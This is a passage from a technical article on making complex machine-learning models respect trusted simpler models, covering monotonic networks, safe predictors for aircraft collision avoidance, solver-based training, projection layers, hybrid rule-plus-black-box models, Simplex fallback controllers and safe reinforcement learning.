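$$x_i \le x_i' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_d) \le f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_d)$$

Developers can build this into a neural network through the signs of its weights. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j v_j\, \sigma\Big(c_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i\Big)$$

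where $\sigma$ is a function that never falls. If no weight $w_{ji}$ or $v_j$ is negative, raising $x_i$ cannot lower any inner sum, so it cannot lower the prediction. Developers usually let training choose any number and then use its absolute value as the weight. Inputs without a rule can pass through an unrestricted network first, because they stay the same when only the risk factor changes.

A network that is monotonic in asthma cannot treat asthma as protective for any patient. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) gives similar examples, such as the rule that a higher dose should not lower predicted toxicity. It adds that a rule built into the network's structure still holds on cases unlike the training data, where a training penalty may have had no effect.

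The sign restriction can rule out too much. With the most common choice, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, a network without negative weights can only produce curves that bend upwards, so it cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off. Older designs avoided this with S-shaped functions, which are harder to train. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotonic function, provided that the functions $\sigma$ in successive layers flatten out at opposite ends. They also give a layer that allows weights of either sign:

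$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b$$

$W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. When $x$ rises, $\sigma(-x)$ falls or stays level, so its product with a negative weight rises or stays level.

On a heart disease dataset with rules for 2 of its 13 inputs, their network was 94% accurate, compared with 75% to 90% for other monotonic methods. On COMPAS data, it was 69.5% accurate, compared with 67.8% to 69.3% for the others. The widest dataset had 280 inputs, 8 of them with a rule. The researchers noticed no extra running time. Because the other methods were all monotonic too, the comparison does not show how much the rules reduce accuracy. In the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues, adding the rules did not change the AUC.

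Monotonicity makes other guarantees easier to prove. If a model is monotonic in all 46 yes-or-no findings about a patient, its prediction is highest for a patient with every finding. Checking that one prediction is enough to show that none exceeds a given limit, whereas an arbitrary model could require checking every combination of findings.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to prove that simulated physical systems never enter an unsafe state. The largest example has 13,659 variables. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs required grows linearly with the number of variables, whereas it grows exponentially for many earlier methods. The method is for systems that evolve over time, and nobody seems to have shown the same for predictors learned from patient records.

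### Blending predictors that each obey a rule

Some rules apply only to certain inputs. For example, a hospital might require a predicted risk of at least 20% for every patient aged 90 or over. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, handle one such rule with two predictors. $G_1$ obeys the rule everywhere, because its last step forces the output into the allowed range, and $G_0$ is unrestricted. They blend the two:

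$$F(x) = \varsigma(x)\, G_0(x) + (1 - \varsigma(x))\, G_1(x)$$

The function $\varsigma$ is 0 inside the region where the rule applies and rises towards 1 far from it. Suppose that for a patient aged 85, $\varsigma$ is 0.6, $G_0$ predicts 8% and $G_1$ predicts 25%. The blended prediction is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 25% = 14.8%. From age 90, the model uses only $G_1$, so the prediction is at least 20%. The prediction does not jump at the boundary.

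With two rules there are four predictors, which obey neither rule, only the first, only the second, or both. Their weights are

$$w_{00} = \varsigma_1\varsigma_2, \quad w_{10} = (1-\varsigma_1)\varsigma_2, \quad w_{01} = \varsigma_1(1-\varsigma_2), \quad w_{11} = (1-\varsigma_1)(1-\varsigma_2)$$

Where the first rule applies, $\varsigma_1 = 0$, so the two predictors that ignore it have no weight. The other two give allowed outputs, and their weighted average is also allowed if the allowed set is convex, which means that it contains everything between any two of its members. (The set "below 10 or above 50" is not convex, because it contains 5 and 60 but not their average, 32.5.) The argument works for any parameter values, so the guarantee holds even before training.

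Blending could also apply a band only within the region of reliability. If $G_1$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of the trusted model and $\varsigma$ is 0 throughout the region, then $F$ also stays within $\varepsilon$ of the trusted model there and can depart from it gradually outside the region.

Mell and colleagues tested their method on aircraft collision avoidance. A new family of warning systems, ACAS X, looks up its advice to pilots in a very large table, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked such networks for a simplified system and found thousands of situations in which the networks gave unsafe advice (*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, 2019). Advice is unsafe here if no later advice could prevent a near miss.

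The system scores nine possible pieces of advice and gives the one with the highest score. The natural rule is that unsafe advice must never have the highest score, but the set of scores that satisfies it is not convex. Mell and colleagues therefore required unsafe advice to have the lowest score, which is stricter. They trained separate networks for two of the possible previous pieces of advice:

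| Previous advice | Network | Accuracy | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute | Ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0% |

The guarantee barely reduced accuracy, but the safe network had 2,880 nodes and the ordinary one had 270, so part of the safe network's accuracy may come from its size. The safe network needed 30 predictors, although they shared their first four layers. In the worst case, $c$ rules require $2^c$ predictors, which is over a thousand for ten rules. Fewer are needed when few rules apply to the same inputs. The problem was also small, with only a handful of inputs to each network, such as the altitude and climb rates of the two aircraft.

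### Searching for weights that provably obey the rule

Developers can write the rule as a logical formula and use a solver to find weights that satisfy it, so they don't have to design a structure for each kind of rule. *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) does this for linear models.

Take the rule that a bank must refuse anyone with no credit history and an income below $5,000. Suppose that the model approves a loan when its score is positive, that a missing credit history adds nothing to the score, and that all inputs other than income lie between 0 and 1. The highest score that such an applicant could get is at most

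$$b + \max(0,\, 5000\,w) + \sum_j \max(0,\, v_j)$$

where $b$ is the constant, $w$ the weight on income and $v_j$ the weights on the other inputs. If this sum is below zero, the model refuses every such applicant. A rule about infinitely many possible people has become one condition on the weights. A solver can carry out this kind of reasoning for many other rules.

The solver also has to fit the data. SaDe turns each training case into a soft requirement, for instance that the score be above 1 for a good borrower. It then asks for weights that obey the rule and meet as many soft requirements as possible. Solving this for all cases at once became too slow beyond a few dozen, so SaDe works in steps:

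1. It takes a small batch of training cases.
2. It calculates in which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss.
3. It draws a box around the nearby weights in that direction.
4. The solver looks inside the box for weights that obey the rule and fit the batch well.
5. If it finds none, SaDe steps back and tries the next batch.

Every set of weights that the solver returns obeys the rule, and SaDe keeps the one with the lowest loss.

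Goyal and colleagues tested SaDe on 793 songs, 614 loan applications and 1,000 households. Its accuracy was 80.8% on the songs and 78.0% on the loans, compared with about 83% and 78% for models trained with a penalty. Its error on household expenses was lower, but none of the differences was significant. Training took roughly twice as long on the loans, 6 times as long on the songs and 30 times as long on the households.

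For songs and loans, it worked just as well to use a much simpler method, training an ordinary model and then changing any prediction that broke the rule. Goyal and colleagues point out that this requires knowing how to repair a prediction. If a household's predicted expenses add up to more than its income, it is unclear which expenses to reduce.

Their later method, DeepSaDe, extends the search to neural networks. The solver sets only the last layer, and ordinary training sets the rest. To make the guarantee cover all inputs, DeepSaDe calculates the range of values the last layer could receive, and the solver finds weights that obey the rule throughout that range. On the largest dataset, which had 41,417 households, training took about 28 hours, compared with 4 minutes for a network with a penalty. DeepSaDe's average squared error was also higher, at 38.4 compared with 30.5.

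Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that one major type of solver has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. They still regard scale as an important challenge for exact methods.

### Moving a prediction to the nearest allowed one

Recent work often avoids the search by correcting the network's output. A *projection* replaces the raw output with the closest one that obeys the rule:

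$$f(x) = \arg\min_{z \in C(x)} \lVert z - f_{\text{raw}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Projection is one answer to the problem with household expenses. If a network predicts three expenses of $500, $400 and $200 for a household with an income of $1,000, the projection subtracts $33.33 from each. When the allowed set is convex and contains the true values, projection never increases the squared error.

*Pinet* (2025) makes the projection the last layer of a network, so that training accounts for the correction, and it handles a wide range of convex rules. *CAffNet* (2026) guarantees that the output obeys linear rules that change with the input, and *HardNet++* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear rules. The nonlinear guarantee is slightly weaker, because it holds under certain regularity conditions and to within a tolerance that developers can make as small as they like. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained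 End-to-End Learning* (2026) cautions that researchers know less about how close such networks come to the best allowed solution, particularly when the last layer changes the output a lot.

*Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) uses a projection to enforce the rule that a gas well's forecast output never rises. The model predicts a well's output from the first fifth of its producing life, using data on more than 35,000 wells. The projection averages neighbouring values that break the rule, so a forecast of 10, 7, 9, 5 becomes 10, 8, 8, 5.

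Enforcing the rule increased the average squared error by at most 0.5%. The increase may mean that output from real wells sometimes rises, or it may come from the method itself, which projects 100 simulated forecasts and then averages them. Abraha and Lucet say that the constraints guarantee the rule is followed but do not improve accuracy, and that other forecasters could add the same projection with a similar increase in error.

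### Rules that a useless prediction can satisfy

Guaranteeing that a model follows a rule does not guarantee that its predictions are useful. A model that gives every patient a risk of 11% satisfies the asthma rule and every other rule that a risk factor must not lower the prediction. Similarly, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies any rule about whom it must refuse.

DeepSaDe trained a network to read four handwritten digits under the rule that the predicted digits must add up to more than 10. All its predictions obeyed the rule, but it read all four digits correctly in only 6.6% of cases. An ordinary network did so in 23.9% of cases and broke the rule in 12%. The DeepSaDe network took about 63 hours to train, while the ordinary one took less than an hour.

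Defenders of hard constraints can fairly reply that the rule was never meant to make predictions accurate. Developers still train for the lowest loss among the models that satisfy the rule, and they can measure the chosen model's accuracy on held-out data. The guarantee therefore replaces only the tests of whether the model follows the rule.

The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that some networks keep aircraft apart if the aircraft move within certain limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. SaDe's guarantee covers only a stated range for each input. By default, this is the range in the training data, which would exclude a patient older than anyone in it. A model that handles recorded asthma correctly also doesn't protect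 patients whose asthma was never recorded.

If the rule is wrong, a hard constraint is riskier than a penalty, because no amount of data can outweigh it. The 1,000 household records used to test SaDe contained 862 violations of the spending rules. A model that always obeys those rules must mispredict the expenses of every household that breaks them, and Goyal and colleagues left such households out when they measured SaDe's error.

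The same could happen with the dosing formula. If the manufacturer changed the drug so that patients who used to need 40 mg now needed 52 mg, the constrained model would underdose them all by at least 7 mg, even after training on thousands of correct doses. Developers could notice this because the corrections would cluster at the upper edge of the band.

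## Letting the simple model answer some of the cases

The methods described so far use the complex model to predict every case but restrict its predictions. A hybrid model instead uses the simple model for the cases it covers and a black box for the rest, so nothing the black box has learned affects predictions for the covered cases.

### Dividing the cases

Let $t$ be the simple model, $b$ the black box and $\Omega$ the set of cases that the simple model covers. The hybrid model is

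$$f(x) = \begin{cases} t(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega \\ b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its *transparency* is the share of cases in $\Omega$. At 0 the black box answers everything, and at 1 the simple model does.

Suppose a hospital sends 60% of its patients to a rule that is right about 95% of them, and the other 40% to a black box that is right about 88% of them. The total accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 88\% = 92.2\%$$

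It is tempting to compare this with 88% and conclude that the hybrid model gains 4.2 percentage points. But the 88% describes only the patients whom the rule does not cover. Used alone, the black box would also answer the other 60%, who are probably easier. The real difference depends on those patients only:

$$\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(b) = \text{transparency} \times \big(\text{accuracy of } t \text{ on } \Omega - \text{accuracy of } b \text{ on } \Omega\big)$$

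| Black box's accuracy on the 60% | Black box alone | Hybrid model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 92.2% | +3.0 points |
| 95% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 0 |
| 98% | 94.0% | 92.2% | −1.8 points |

On covered cases the hybrid model gives the simple model's answer, so it has no negative flips, even on new patients, which the subsumption constraint cannot guarantee. But it also has no positive flips on those cases, so the rule's mistakes, which affect 3% of all patients here, remain however good the black box becomes.

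A hospital that already has a trusted model could let $\Omega$ be its region of reliability, so that the existing evidence would apply to the covered cases unchanged. Most research on hybrid models starts from a black box instead, and learns both the simple model and its region from data. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write the general objective for rules as

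$$\min \;\; \frac{\text{errors}}{n} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules}) + \beta \times (\text{share of cases left to the black box})$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule that leaves transparency unchanged must prevent errors on at least 1% of the training cases. With $\beta = 0.05$, training allows up to five extra errors for every 100 cases moved from the black box to the rules.

### Rule sets and linear scores

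In *Hybrid Predictive Models*, Wang and Lin (2021) use two sets of if-then rules. A case that satisfies any rule in the first set gets the answer "yes". Otherwise, a case that satisfies any rule in the second set gets "no", and the black box answers the remaining cases. Their objective has the same three parts, but they count the conditions in the rules instead of the rules.

The number of possible rule sets is far too large to try them all, so they search step by step. The search starts with no rules, which means that the black box answers everything. Each step makes one small change, chosen with roughly equal probability from three kinds:

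- remove a rule, to make the model simpler
- add a rule, to cover more cases
- pick a case that the model gets wrong, and add or remove a rule to correct it

The search always accepts a change that improves the objective. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts one that worsens the objective, but less often as the search goes on.

The method needs only the black box's answers on the training cases, not its formula. A company could therefore keep its model secret while a hospital builds rules around it.

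Wang and Lin also give a version that uses one weighted sum of the inputs and two cut-offs. Cases above the upper cut-off get "yes", cases below the lower one get "no", and the black box classifies the cases in between. Those cases are near the boundary, where a linear model makes most of its mistakes. The objective penalises the distance between the cut-offs, so that the linear model covers more cases. With the usual loss functions the problem is convex, and a solver can find the best weights and cut-offs together.

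Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, extend this to more than two classes and call the method MALC. Each class $k$ has its own linear score $w_k \cdot x$ and its own margin $\theta_k$. The linear part answers "class $k$" only if

$$w_k \cdot x - w_j \cdot x \ge \theta_k \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

and the black box answers if no class meets this condition. Suppose the scores for three illnesses are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3. The first leads by 0.7, so the linear part answers if that illness's margin is 0.5, and the black box answers if it is 1.

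Training minimises

$$L(w, \theta) + C_1 \sum_k \theta_k + C_2\, r(w)$$

where $r$ discourages large or numerous weights. The loss $L$ treats a case differently depending on whether the black box is right about it. If it is right, the linear part only has to avoid giving a wrong answer, since leaving the case to the black box is good enough. If the black box is wrong, the correct class has to lead by its full margin. Raising $C_1$ shrinks the margins and raises the transparency, and once every margin is zero the linear part answers everything.

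### A rule list with a certificate

A step-by-step search can miss the best rules, and it gives developers little control over transparency. Ferry and colleagues ran the hybrid rule set method repeatedly on census data about income. As they raised $\beta$, transparency jumped from 0 to about 0.5 with no values in between, and runs that differed only in their random numbers gave different transparencies.

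*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) presents another method, the companion rule list. The method learns one ordered list of rules and lets users choose the rule after which the black box takes over, so a single list offers several levels of transparency. Its results also varied between runs. In half of the runs on data about reoffending, users who wanted a transparency of at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75.

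Ferry and colleagues' own method, HybridCORELS, makes the minimum transparency a hard constraint on the training data. It adapts an earlier algorithm, CORELS, that finds the best ordered list of rules from a fixed set of candidates. The search builds lists one rule at a time and calculates, for each partial list, the lowest objective that any longer version could reach:

$$\frac{\text{errors so far} + \text{unavoidable errors}}{n} + \lambda \times (\text{rules so far} + 1)$$

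Unavoidable errors come from cases with identical inputs but different outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and a list of two rules has made 50 errors and leaves 20 unavoidable ones. Every extension then has at least 70 errors and three rules, so its objective is at least 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If the search has already found an acceptable list that scores 0.095, it can discard all the extensions without examining them. A search that finishes this way proves that no better list exists.

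The optimality guarantee depends on which model is trained first. In the black-box-first version, the black box is fixed, and the rules can correct its mistakes. The certificate guarantees that no other sufficiently transparent list of candidate rules achieves a better objective with this black box on the training data. In the rules-first version, the black box does not exist yet, so the search assumes that it will make only the unavoidable errors. The rules are optimal for the whole system only if that assumption holds.

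In return, the rules-first version lets developers train the black box for the cases it will receive. Ferry and colleagues still train it on all the cases, to avoid overfitting, but count each case the rules don't cover $e^\alpha$ times (about 2.7 times for $\alpha = 1$ and 7.4 times for $\alpha = 2$). For one type of black box, $\alpha = 2$ improved accuracy on held-out uncovered cases in 93% of the experiments, and the largest gain from any such weighting was 2.27 percentage points.

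Neither certificate covers new cases or rules outside the candidate set, which contained at most 300 rules. Even the best list available may be wrong too often for a hospital to rely on, so it still has to be tested like any other simple model.

### Accuracy at different levels of transparency

One of Ferry and colleagues' tasks was to predict whether people in Texas had a job, from the census records of 203,358 of them. For each method, they print the most accurate hybrid model with a transparency between 0.6 and 0.8, all for the same split of the data:

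| Method | Rules | Transparency | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

The last three are nearly equal, so the certificate added little accuracy in this example. HybridCORELS did as well as or better than the other methods, except for the rules-first version on the employment data at transparencies above 0.85. On both census tasks, rules could answer about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the black box alone.

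On the reoffending data, some hybrid models were more accurate than the black box. One applied three rules about age and earlier crimes before using a random forest. The rules covered 42.7% of cases, and the whole model was 68.1% accurate.

Ferry and colleagues explain such gains as protection against overfitting. In their example, a square is divided into 36 small squares, and a black box can label each one "yes" or "no" independently, which gives $2^{36}$ possible models. If a hybrid model replaces the middle 16 squares with four larger ones, only $2^{24}$ models are possible. The allowance for the gap between training error and true error would then be about 16% smaller at 95% confidence, under the theorem that Rudin and Carlson state. Ferry and colleagues also prove their own bound, which is tightest at some intermediate level of transparency. They warn that this bound is loose, so developers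 have to find the best level by experiment.

In 2020, Rafique and colleagues found that most of the 72 people they asked would give up at most 5% in accuracy for a model they could read. Fully interpretable models sometimes lost more than 10% on the paper's public datasets, and most participants were willing to use a hybrid model instead. If a simple model is 10 points less accurate overall, giving it a random half of the cases lowers accuracy by 5 points, and giving it the easier half lowers it by less.

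*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* describes a larger evaluation, with 154 people. Their preferences varied so much that the paper recommends letting each user choose the level of transparency. Both studies record what people say they want, which may differ from what would be best for the patients or defendants.

More recent work has improved the tools for building the simple part. Vidal and Ferry note that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small number of inputs, because the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. The pneumonia project's 46 inputs, each reduced to yes or no, allow 4,232 rules with one or two conditions and about 126,000 with up to three.

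Ferry and colleagues suggested decision trees as the next candidate for a hybrid model. SPLIT, a 2025 method in Vidal and Ferry's survey, finds near-optimal trees much faster by searching exhaustively near the top of the tree and taking shortcuts near the bottom. A 2026 method shrinks a large collection of trees while guaranteeing the same answers wherever the original is confident and the case resembles the data. The smaller collection could answer those cases and the original could answer the rest without changing any prediction, but the smaller collection might still be too large to read.

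### Guarantees on coverage and mistakes

HybridCORELS can take a long time to finish. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) use a faster method and prove a limit on how far its result can fall short of the best. They call transparency *coverage*, and measure mistakes as the share of covered cases that the rules get wrong.

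Their algorithm builds an ordered list of rules. At each step, it adds the rule with the lowest share of mistakes among those that would cover enough new cases. It stops when the list covers as many cases as the developers asked for.

Suppose that some list with $k$ rules has coverage $c$ and a mistake rate $b$. For any two numbers $0 < \alpha < \beta < 1$, suitable settings make the algorithm produce a list with

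$$\text{at most } \frac{k}{\alpha} \text{ rules}, \qquad \text{coverage of at least } (1-\beta)\,c, \qquad \text{a mistake rate of at most } \frac{b}{\beta - \alpha}$$

The main step of the proof shows that each rule the algorithm picks has a mistake rate of at most $b/(\beta-\alpha)$. The algorithm stops once it has covered a share $1-\beta$ of what the good list covers, so until then at least a share $\beta$ of the good list's cases remain uncovered. Some of the good list's rules may cover too few new cases for the algorithm to consider, but together those rules account for at most a share $\alpha$. The remaining rules therefore cover at least a share $\beta-\alpha$, and they cannot make more mistakes than the whole list did. At least one of them must have a mistake rate within this bound, and the algorithm picks a rule that is at least as good.

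Take a good list of five rules that covers 60% of cases with 5% mistakes:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Rules, at most | Coverage, at least | Mistake rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 20 | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 50 | 6% | 6.25% |

These are worst cases, and neither would reassure a hospital. The algorithm may also need rules longer than those in the good list, because in the proof it can combine up to $k$ of the original conditions in one rule.

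The guarantee applies to the training data. Frost and colleagues give a formula for the number of training cases needed to extend it to new cases. For five rules chosen from 1,000 candidates, coverage of at least 50% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 1.4 million cases at 95% confidence. Directly estimating the mistake rate of one finished list to within the same margin takes only about 740 held-out cases that the rules cover.

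The experiments went much better than the worst case. Frost and colleagues compared hybrid models with the best of several black boxes on 13 datasets. Six of them show the range:

| Dataset | Black box alone | Hybrid model | Cases answered by rules | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |
| Diabetes | 75.9% | 75.6% | 62.6% | 4 |
| Income | 84.0% | 83.5% | 89.6% | 21 |
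| Spam | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 20 |
| Mammograms | 79.6% | 79.1% | 95.3% | 15 |
| Reoffending | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |

The losses are small partly because the researchers kept adding rules only while the error on validation data stayed within half a percentage point of the black box's. Coverage, the share of cases the rules handled, is therefore more informative. It averaged 68.6% but ranged from an eighth of the cases to nearly all of them. The rules handled almost all the cases in the reoffending data, which supports Rudin's view that such tasks do not need a black box.

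These rules also give people a dependable reason for a decision. If a bank's first rule is to refuse anyone who uses more than 20% of their available credit, a refused applicant knows that the rule applies to everyone and what would have to change. For a later rule, the reason also includes the earlier rules that did not apply. A separate explanation of a black box isn't guaranteed to hold for every applicant. The bank might tell one applicant that a salary of $15,000 was too low, yet lend to someone who earns $10,000.

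### Falling back on the simple model when a check fails

Engineers who design controllers for machines often reverse this order, letting the complex component act first and the simple one take over when a check fails. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an influential version, the Simplex architecture, which pairs a sophisticated controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller is based on the control laws of the older 747.

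The system must check the complex controller's actions before the machine is in danger, because after that the simple controller may be unable to help. Let $E$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The system follows the complex controller only if its next action would leave the machine in $E$; otherwise it follows the simple one. A machine that starts in $E$ therefore stays there, and the simple controller can take over at any moment, so the machine remains safe however bad the complex controller is.

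The timing matters. For instance, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If the system checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the brakes have to take over while the obstacle is at least 27 metres away. If the system waits until the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car will hit it even if the brakes work perfectly.

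A predictor could also fall back on a simpler model. A hospital might follow a complex dosing model unless a patient's inputs break a relationship that held throughout the training data, and use the established formula for those patients. This helps only if the formula is more accurate than the complex model on the patients this check flags. Suppose the check flags 10% of patients, and the complex model is right about 60% of them. Overall accuracy rises by one percentage point if the formula is right about 70% of the flagged patients, and falls by one point if it is right about 50%. The formula's accuracy on ordinary patients isn't enough to show that switching would help, because the formula may also be unreliable for unusual patients.

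*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) applies fallback to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Its method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy (a rule for choosing actions) that developers obtained from a simulator or old data. The system learns a bolder policy while it operates, but must keep the expected total harm, such as from hitting obstacles, within a limit $d$.

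Before each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, SOOPER checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau < t} \gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

The first term is the cost so far, with later costs counting for less because $\gamma$ is below 1. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the conservative policy afterwards, including a penalty for uncertainty about what the action will do. If the condition fails, the system takes the conservative policy's action instead.

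Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. An action with an estimated future cost of 3 is allowed, because the total is 9. If uncertainty adds 2 to that estimate, the total is 11 and the system falls back. As the system gathers data, its uncertainty shrinks and it falls back less often.

SOOPER trains the bolder policy in a learned simulation that ends whenever the check would fail. The policy then receives only a cautious estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have collected from that point on. Training therefore favours behaviour that never triggers the fallback, when a safe and better alternative to the fallback exists.

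Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. They also prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero as the episodes accumulate. The proofs need several assumptions:

- random disturbances follow a bell curve
- the system's behaviour changes smoothly, with known limits on how sharply and on how complicated it can be
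- the learned model's stated uncertainty covers the truth
- the conservative policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best safe policy would

The guarantee depends mostly on the last assumption, which amounts to having a trusted model that is reliable everywhere the system might go. The guarantee also applies to the average cost across runs, so a policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 100 in one run meets a budget of 1. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular dangerous states and systems that cannot restart after each episode to future work.

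In five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the conservative policy had trained on, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning. It ended up performing as well as or better than every other method that stayed within budget. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, it stayed within the budget and ended with roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy. In these experiments, SOOPER estimated uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagreed, which usually works but does not guarantee the coverage that the proof requires.

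### When the hardest cases go to the black box

Hybrid models that learn rules tend to use the rules for the easy cases and leave the hard ones to the black box. In the example where the rule handles 60% of patients and the black box 40%, the rule makes mistakes on 3.0% of all patients and the black box on 4.8%, so the black box makes 62% of the errors. A critic can fairly object that people most need to follow the reasoning in the hard cases.

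The objection is weaker if a hospital would otherwise use the black box for everyone, since the hybrid model makes some of the predictions readable and leaves the rest no worse. It also leaves fewer predictions to check regularly. Ferry and colleagues suggest that experts certify the rules once and then regularly review the black box's decisions. At a transparency of 70%, a hospital making 1,000 predictions a week would have 300 to review.

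The objection is stronger where everyone is owed an explanation, and Frost and colleagues accept that hybrid models may be unsuitable when regulators require one for every person. Coverage can also differ between groups. If the rules handle 80% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones, and the groups are equally large, the reported transparency is 55%, but most older applicants get no explanation. Developers can detect this by reporting transparency separately for each group.

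Reading the rules does not protect the patients they don't cover, as the asthma fault shows. "Asthma means low risk" fits the pneumonia records well, so a hybrid model might well learn it. If a doctor noticed the rule and deleted it, patients with asthma would go to the black box, which has probably learned the same pattern. The doctor should instead replace it with a rule that rates these patients as high risk, and put that rule first. Held-out accuracy would fall, but no patient with recorded asthma would reach the black box.

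Wang and Lin point out that a human decision-maker can replace the black box on the cases the rule doesn't cover. If the rule covers 60% of patients, doctors would decide the other 40%, and the hospital would lose accuracy only if the doctors were right less often than the black box's 88%.

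## Whether a constrained model inherits the trust placed in the simple one

A hospital might reason that its doctors can trust a complex model because the model respects a rule they have trusted for years. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The trusted model is reliable within its region of reliability.
2. The complex model does at least as well there.
3. New cases from the region resemble the cases on which testers checked this.
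4. Outside the region, the complex model is at least as good as the alternatives, such as the simple model or a doctor's judgement.

If all four premises hold, people can rely on the complex model. A constraint supports only the second premise. It doesn't test the trusted model's record, affect which patients arrive, or restrict the complex model outside the region. Even the second premise often needs a separate test, because a model can meet a subsumption constraint on its training cases and violate it on new ones.

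*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) helps keep these premises apart. It describes people as trusting a model to fulfil a contract, which is to do particular tasks for a particular population. A model's trustworthiness is then the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Testers can measure this probability directly if they have plenty of labelled cases from the right population, but otherwise have to infer it from other evidence. A hospital can usually measure it inside the region of reliability but often has to infer it outside.

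Shen also argues that people need to be able to run a model on cases they choose, but do not need to read it. Shen grants that readable models can help when people have not fully specified what they want from one.

### How the errors add up

Suppose the trusted model is wrong about a share $\alpha$ of the cases in its region of reliability, and a share $q$ of those cases are negative flips. Since only negative flips can make the complex model less accurate than the trusted one, its error rate there is at most $\alpha + q$. If $\alpha$ is 4% and $q$ is 0.5%, the complex model is wrong about at most 4.5% of cases. (If each figure is an upper limit with 95% confidence, the sum holds with at least 90% confidence.)

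This limit applies to the population that testers sampled. The population in use may be different. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the two populations in the share of cases that fit any one description, including descriptions that mention the outcome. Then

$$\text{error of } f \text{ in use} \;\le\; \alpha + q + d$$

Suppose both models predict survival for every patient with asthma, and the death rates are the invented ones from the asthma example. In the records, 5% of these patients die, so $\alpha$ is 5%, and there are no negative flips. If doctors then send such patients home, 25% die. Their charts look the same as before, but their death rate has risen by 20 percentage points, so $d$ is 20% and both models are now wrong about 25% of them. A constraint can lower $q$, but it cannot change $\alpha$ or $d$.

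### What a copy keeps of the original's trustworthiness

Philosophers of computing have asked a closely related question about copies. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, start from a system that people already trust. They count a second system as a copy if it uses a different learning method on the same data, or the same method on different data. For one kind of case, let $f_i$ be the probability that the original gives to outcome $i$, and $g_i$ the probability that the copy gives. Some outcomes are relevant and others are not. They define four kinds of copy:

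- *Justifiably trustworthy*: $g_i = f_i$ for every outcome.
- *Equally trustworthy*: $g_i = f_i$ for every relevant outcome.
- *Weakly trustworthy*: $g_i \ge f_i$ for every relevant outcome, and the copy gives zero probability to exactly the same outcomes as the original.
- *Almost trustworthy*: $g_i \ge f_i$ for every relevant outcome, with no condition on zeros.

One of their examples is software that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is, where only moderate or worse disease matters. With invented percentages, the four kinds of copy could look like this:

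| System | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Justifiably trustworthy copy | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
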